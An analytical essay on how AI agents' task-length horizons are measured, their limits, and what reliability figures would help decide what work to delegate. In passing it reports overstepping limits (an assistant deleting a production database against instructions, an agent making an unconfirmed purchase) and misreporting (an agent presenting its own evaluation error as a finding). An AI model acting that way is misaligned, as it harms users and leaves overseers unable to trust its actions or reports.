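
The first two agents are nearly the same, although one has ten times the horizon of the other. The third agent also has ten times the horizon of the second, and is far better.

The three agents share a slope in Nguyen and Fithian's sense, so they rank in the same order at every level of success, but the ratios between their horizons change with the level. At 80%, the second agent's horizon is 56 seconds and the third's is 75 minutes, a ratio of 80 instead of 10.

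Nguyen and Fithian's corrections were largest for agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the corrected estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Current agents are well past this range. But nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily with length among tasks that take a week or a month, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that suites of longer tasks may have other stretches where difficulty stays flat or rises steeply.

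### Other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software is also a poor guide to other work. When METR applied its method to other kinds of tasks, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where agents must work from what is on the screen. Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception. At that ratio, an agent with a five-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 3 to 8 minutes on visual computer use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

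In some areas, the time a task takes people barely predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 paper by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer, was unrelated to how often a model succeeded, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

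When task length only weakly predicts success, the success curve is almost flat, and a small change in success rate moves the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent's success rate on tasks as long as its current horizon rises from 50% to 55%, while the curve's slope, β, stays the same. The horizon grows by a quarter if β is 0.9, but becomes more than seven times as long if β is 0.1.

METR defends comparing growth across domains because it found similar exponential trends in several areas, even though the horizons themselves were very different. In a comment on Transformer, a publication about AI, the critic Witkin replies that these trends are less independent evidence than they seem, because many of the other benchmarks also use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that guessed times are the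 least serious of these problems for a trend, because errors in the level of the horizon mostly don't affect its doubling time. Training for the benchmarks is more serious, because it could make scores grow faster than performance on other work.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* raises a similar doubt about the recent speed-up. It found acceleration on three measures, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training and a program can easily check the answers. The acceleration may not extend to other areas.

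### Where agents and people cross

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so asking an agent for 50% success at every length may hold it to a standard that people don't meet. METR's contractors completed a little more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. An agent that completed 30% of them would beat the contractors at that length, even though its 50% horizon would be shorter than 12 hours.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore proposes comparing agents with people, using the task length at which their success curves cross. The figure in its title is about 844,000 years. Progress is much faster by this measure, and the post argues that trends at a fixed success rate understate how quickly agents are approaching human-level horizons.

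The crossing point grows quickly because the two curves are nearly parallel. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and a β of 0.5, and agents have a β of 0.6. Because the agents' curve is only slightly steeper, a small improvement in the agents moves the crossing point a long way.

| Agent's 50% horizon | Length at which people overtake the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 minutes |
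| 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 hours | 540 hours |
| 8 hours | 34,500 hours |

Each doubling of the agent's horizon multiplies the crossing point by 2^(0.6/(0.6 − 0.5)), or 64. If the two slopes were equal, the curves would never cross, so the same side would do better at every task length.

The same arithmetic makes the crossing point extremely sensitive to the human data. If people's 50% horizon were three hours instead of an hour and a half, the crossing point for an agent with a four-hour horizon would fall from 540 hours to 17. The post's author concedes this but replies that a stronger human baseline delayed the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. That is plausible, because in the example an agent could make up for the stronger baseline with less than one doubling of its own horizon.

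The argument against a fixed success rate is reasonable, but METR's human curve is a poor basis for the alternative. The pay scheme encouraged contractors to give up on long tasks, so people's true success rates on those tasks are probably higher, and the curves would then cross at a shorter task length. No task in the suite at the time was longer than 30 hours, so the crossing at 444 billion minutes comes entirely from extrapolating the fitted curves.

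### How people read the chart

Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, reports that the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, called the graph the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin also writes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

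The chart can't support that conclusion without evidence about other kinds of work. METR agrees, and writes on its own page that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. The suite mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its tasks need little background knowledge. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that extrapolated horizons are far longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their own work.

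METR also accepts part of the complaint about its tasks. Kwa writes that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which may introduce some selection bias. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating how well agents do real work, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the AI companies' training exercises, and Kwa considers that hard.

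News reports often treat a longer horizon as if it made an AI better by the same factor. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. With a β of 0.9, doubling an agent's horizon raises its success rate from 50% to 65% on tasks at the old horizon, and to 94% on tasks where it was already 90%. Whether either change makes the agent twice as good depends on what the work is worth.

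Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Lewis accepts that scores can usually show which model is better, but argues that they can't show by how much, or whether progress is speeding up. For a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, raising the success rate from zero to a few per cent could matter far more than all the later gains.

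The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a clear example that supports Lewis's argument. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores correct for it, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. But the scale is even only in terms of odds and only for one set of tasks, and someone would still have to decide how much an improvement in odds matters. METR's claim that the length of software tasks agents can complete has grown exponentially doesn't depend on that decision, but a claim that AI itself is improving exponentially does.

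The unit also becomes less clear as horizons grow. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and managers, while all the tasks in METR's earlier suite were self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone. Kwa thinks there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which an agent and a person interact repeatedly.

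## Can the number tell anyone what work to hand over, and what should be reported with it?

The agent with the longer 50% horizon can be the worse choice for a job. Agent A has an 8-hour horizon and completes about 84% of 30-minute tasks. Agent B has a 4-hour horizon but a steeper curve, and completes about 92% of them. Suppose a success is worth $50 and an unnoticed failure costs $200. A earns 0.84 × 50 − 0.16 × 200, or about $10 a task on average, and B earns about $31.

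If a success is worth V and a failure costs C, handing over a task pays when

success rate > C/(V + C)

With these figures the break-even rate is 80%, so the longest tasks worth giving to A and B are those at their 80% horizons, 48 and 76 minutes. This assumes that V and C grow in the same proportion as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon marks the longest worthwhile task only if a failure costs as much as a success is worth. If a failure costs 99 times as much, the owner needs the 99% horizon. In a January note for METR, Kwa warns that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks.

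### When checking is cheap

The cost of a failure depends on whether someone catches it. In the table, a check catches every failure, so a failed attempt costs only as much as the check.

| Task | Terms | A earns per task | B earns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, worth $50 | Unnoticed failure costs $50 | $34 | $42 |
| | Unnoticed failure costs $200 | $10 | $31 |
| | Unnoticed failure costs $1,000 | −$117 | −$30 |
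| | Every attempt gets a $20 check | $22 | $26 |
| 8 hours, worth $800 | Unnoticed failure costs $3,200 | −$1,200 | −$1,987 |
| | Every attempt gets a $100 check | $300 | $143 |

A perfect check is worth buying when it costs less than the failure rate times the cost of a failure. If an unnoticed failure on the short task costs $200, that product is $32 for A and $15 for B, so the $20 check is worth buying for A but not for B.

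A is the better agent on tasks longer than two hours, but neither agent completes more than 70% of them. If an unnoticed failure does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good, neither agent is worth using on these tasks without checking its work. A is therefore the right choice for long tasks whose failures are easy to detect, such as work on a program that has a thorough set of tests.

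These calculations leave out the price of running the agent and the time people spend on it. Kwa argues that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because even if an agent needs half as many interventions, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer. To estimate savings from a horizon, someone would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing the remaining work themselves.

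### How bad a failure is, and who notices

Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to a badly formatted answer and a deleted database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, cites two incidents from 2025. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

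According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the severity of agents' failures is commonly heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. This makes the average cost of a failure hard to estimate from a test. Suppose 99 in 100 of B's failures cost $20 and the other costs $100,000. The average failure then costs about $1,020, and B loses an average of about $32 per 30-minute task. A tester who examined 50 failures would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones, and in that case would estimate that B earned $45 a task.

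Some failures also look like successes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave agents its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. This was more harmful than a crash would have been, because a colleague could have acted on the false finding.

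A single pass rate can also hide how much useful work a failed attempt produced. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 prompts. Each fully completed 26% of them. NanoBot also partly completed four more, bringing its total to 43%, while OpenClaw partly completed none. OpenClaw took about three times as long and used 19 times as much memory at its peak. Four prompts is a small difference, and it matters only if a person can finish the job from where the agent stopped.

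### Success rates at work

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete the research tasks its staff give them. It published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated rates for work done without human intervention.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
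| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affected the success rate more than this doubling of length did. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. Part of that gap could come from length, if monitoring jobs are shorter. If success and failure had the same dollar values as in the $50 task, monitoring would fall just short of the 80% break-even rate. Writing serving code would be worth delegating only if a failure cost less than a third of what a success is worth.

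Even then, the type of work with the higher success rate isn't necessarily safer to hand over, because success rates don't measure how quickly someone will notice a failure. If an agent misses a fault in a training run, the fault may go undiscovered for days, while an engineer may see at once that serving code doesn't work.

Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents "fail 75%" of the complex serving tasks. This claim is stronger than OpenAI's measure supports, because the measure counts only success without human intervention. The 75% would also include an agent that finished after one correction from a researcher, although that agent might have saved most of a day's work.

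The rise since March may overstate the agents' improvement. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and people who learn which tasks agents handle well will delegate more of them. The rise could also understate the improvement if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks of the same length.

The agents can be useful even with a success rate below 50%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgment. These views are compatible if a researcher can reject bad work quickly, because a failure then wastes little time and the break-even success rate is low.

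According to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026), OpenAI announced in September that its agents could handle well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with 35% unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours, because an agent may be able to do a well-defined task of several days and still fail most of the shorter tasks its users assign. A manager needs to know the success rate and whether it includes human help.

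Anthropic publishes a similar-sounding figure that measures something else. According to The Rundown AI, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, weighted by human working time. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The calculation includes ratings that Claude generated. Neither company's percentage can be converted into the other's.

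Epoch holds agents to the standard it applies to employees. In October, the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements on each task's checklist. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of their work. Agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. A month later, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models that Epoch tested met the standard, not even the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

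Epoch's choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If a test drops each task that agents master, its scores can stay low even as agents take over more of the work.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

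Naam compared horizons based on benchmarks with horizons based on AI companies' own work. He found that the benchmark horizon at 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The Google figure came from data on the model Gemini 4 Argon. He concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do in practice.

The benchmark side of these ratios is estimated, not measured by METR on the same models. Naam started from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and used estimates that convert this score into a METR horizon. The ratios of 33 and 41 at least compare each company's data with an estimate for the same model.

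Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, by comparing the internal figures with an estimated 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal figures, the matched benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours, and most of the difference between 33 and 133 comes from comparing one company's models with a stronger model.

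The 26.7-hour figure is also hard to believe. METR's 50% horizons have been four to ten times as long as its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours. The Information's figure for the strongest agents in November was about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the 80% horizon would be between 4 and 10 hours, which fits Naam's matched figures much better.

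OpenAI's two published bands allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. Suppose the typical task in each band is at its geometric midpoint, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes. A logistic curve through the October rates then has a β of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. On these estimates, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third while the 50% horizon more than doubled, which agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown slowly.

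But estimating the 80% horizon this way means extending a curve fitted to tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the October rate for the longer band were 32% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16. The choice of tasks could easily change the rate by three percentage points.

The two kinds of horizon also measure task length differently. METR's hours come from contractors who are new to each task, while OpenAI's bands use estimates of human effort on its own research. Contractors can take many times as long as someone who knows the code, so if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task it rates at 12 minutes could take an hour or more on METR's scale. This might explain much of the 33-fold gap.

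Tasks that nobody could complete also count against an agent. A researcher may assign a task that has missing data or depends on an idea that was never going to succeed. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that cuts the 80% horizon to just over a third of its length. If one in five is impossible, there is no 80% horizon. Companies can't remove such tasks from their work the way benchmark designers do when they find them.

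Naam is probably right that agents do much worse on the companies' own work than on METR's tasks. METR also expects agents to do better on its cleaner tasks than on real work, and Epoch's results support this. The factor of 33 is less reliable because it also reflects different ways of estimating human time, different tasks and a conversion between benchmarks. For someone at OpenAI deciding what to delegate, the internal success rates are the better guide, but they are a poor replacement for METR's trend because the mix of internal tasks can change every month.

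### What to report beside the horizon

Several additions would make a published horizon more useful for deciding what tasks to hand over, though some take far more work than others. The table applies to a suite like METR's, in which agents have already attempted each task several times.

| What to report | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Observed success rate by task length, with intervals | No new runs |
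| Slope (β), with an interval | No new runs |
| A second threshold, such as 80%, measured directly | About 250 separate tasks near that length |
| pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed | At least k runs per task, but no new tasks |
| Success rate by type of work | As many tasks for each type as for the whole |
| Severity of failures | A person's time to read each failed run and a sample of the passes |

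Of the additions that need no new test runs, the observed rates are the most useful. They would show where an agent's results depart from the fitted curve, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did on tasks just longer than its 50% horizon. The intervals matter because each band contains few tasks. With 25 separate tasks in a band, a 50% success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

A slope is worth publishing for the same reason, even if it is too noisy to rank agents by. With both h and β, a reader can calculate the break-even length for any costs, within the range the data cover.

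To measure a second threshold directly, a tester chooses a task length and checks whether the agent reaches the required success rate at that length. With 250 tasks, the tester could estimate a success rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. If each task takes a person half an hour, timing three people on every task would take 375 hours of skilled work, not counting the work of writing the tasks.

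Pass^k needs only computing time, and METR already does enough runs to calculate it for small k. Reporting results for each type with the same precision would take a lot of testing, but even a rough split would have separated OpenAI's 79% from its 25%.

People have to read the failed runs, because a scoring program can't. An agent that succeeds on 80% of 250 tasks leaves 50 failures to read. If none of the 50 is catastrophic, the rule of three implies that up to about 6% of the agent's failures could still be. Reviewers can't rule out rare disasters from a sample this size, but they can learn how much harm ordinary failures do and how many an owner would have noticed.

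All these figures also depend on how the agents were tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge that scores the results. A published horizon should include those details, just as a bearing's rated life is given for a specified load.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose a much fuller set of measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and defines twelve measures in four groups:

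- Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is how well success holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorized changes, and how serious the violations are.

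The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from tau-bench. They ran each task five times and then tried five rewordings of it. They also injected tool faults with a probability of 20% and changed the format of the tools. This takes at least a dozen runs per task, but it doesn't require timing people on the tasks.

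Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. The models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

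Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and one of them, tau-bench, supplied only 26 airline tasks. The researchers excluded the other 24 of the original 50 because other researchers had found errors in them. Using only the verified tasks made agents look better calibrated, because an agent that solves a task and is confident about it appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

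Predictable failures help an owner decide which tasks to delegate. Suppose agent A flags 70% of its failures on 30-minute tasks as doubtful, along with 10% of its successes, and the owner gives all flagged tasks to a person. On the original terms, A's earnings rise from $10 to $28 per task, counting flagged tasks as $0. That nearly closes the gap with B, although A's success rate and horizon are unchanged. The test results suggest that owners can't yet count on agents to flag their failures this well. Calibration improved in recent models, but on GAIA their ability to tell their own successes from failures did not noticeably improve, and in some of the newest it got worse.

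Each measure is also a single number that leaves information out. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 even for an agent that always fails, so it means little without the success rate. With only five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

The researchers average three of the four groups into an overall reliability score. They leave out the fourth, safety, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks and one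 with a low-severity violation in 4% both score 0.99. Publishing the number of violations at each level, as the researchers also do, shows the difference.

They suggest that the standard should depend on the use. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant for someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. The reviewer lowers C, which lowers the success rate the agent needs.

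### Measures that depend on task length

The twelve measures don't use the time a task takes a human, but Khanal and colleagues kept it and proposed four measures of how reliability changes with task length. Their tests took more than 23,000 runs, with three attempts per task in each of two scaffolds. A complete set of results for one model takes 2,376 runs.

The reliability decay curve, which plots pass^k for each band of task lengths, is the most informative of the four because it keeps a curve and includes repeated attempts. The paper describes a flat curve as a sign that a model is safe for production use, but a model that fails at every length also has a flat curve, so the curve's height matters too.

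The graceful degradation score gives partial credit. In one task, the agent must fix a program that queries a database too often. It gets 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that does everything except pass the tests scores 0.80. That score is fair if an engineer will finish the job, but far too high if the program goes straight into use.

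The variance amplification factor is the variance in success rates across tasks in the long band (30 minutes to 2 hours) divided by the variance in the short band (up to 5 minutes). It was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group. Khanal and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of capability, not instability. Much of this pattern follows from the models' average success rates. If a model solves each task either every time or never, the variance is m(1 − m), where m is its average success rate. A strong model that drops from 90% on short tasks to 50% on long ones then has a factor of 2.8. A weaker one that drops from 50% to 30% has a factor of 0.84, even though it succeeds less often in both bands.

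The fourth measure, the meltdown onset point, is meant to mark the step at which an agent stops working sensibly. A program flags a meltdown when the mix of tools in the last five calls suddenly becomes much more varied. The strongest models were flagged at the highest rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious strategies. Some of the flags may be false, since an agent can have good reasons to use several different tools in a row. The program would also miss an agent stuck repeating one call, because repetition makes the mix less varied.

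Model rankings in the study also changed between medium and very long tasks, so a buyer who looked at only one length could choose the wrong model. This seems to conflict with METR's evidence that one slope fits all agents. But the tests differ in their models, tasks and scoring, and with 33 tasks for each combination of length and type of work, some rankings would change by chance.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend two plots instead of another score, both using data METR already has. The first places each of the 228 tasks by its human time and its estimated difficulty for AI, with a fitted curve. It shows the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, and the scatter around the curve shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The second shows each agent's estimated success rate at a range of task lengths, so readers can see when a longer horizon involves little improvement.

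These plots would be especially useful for the longer suite METR introduced in November 2026, because they would show whether it also has flat stretches.
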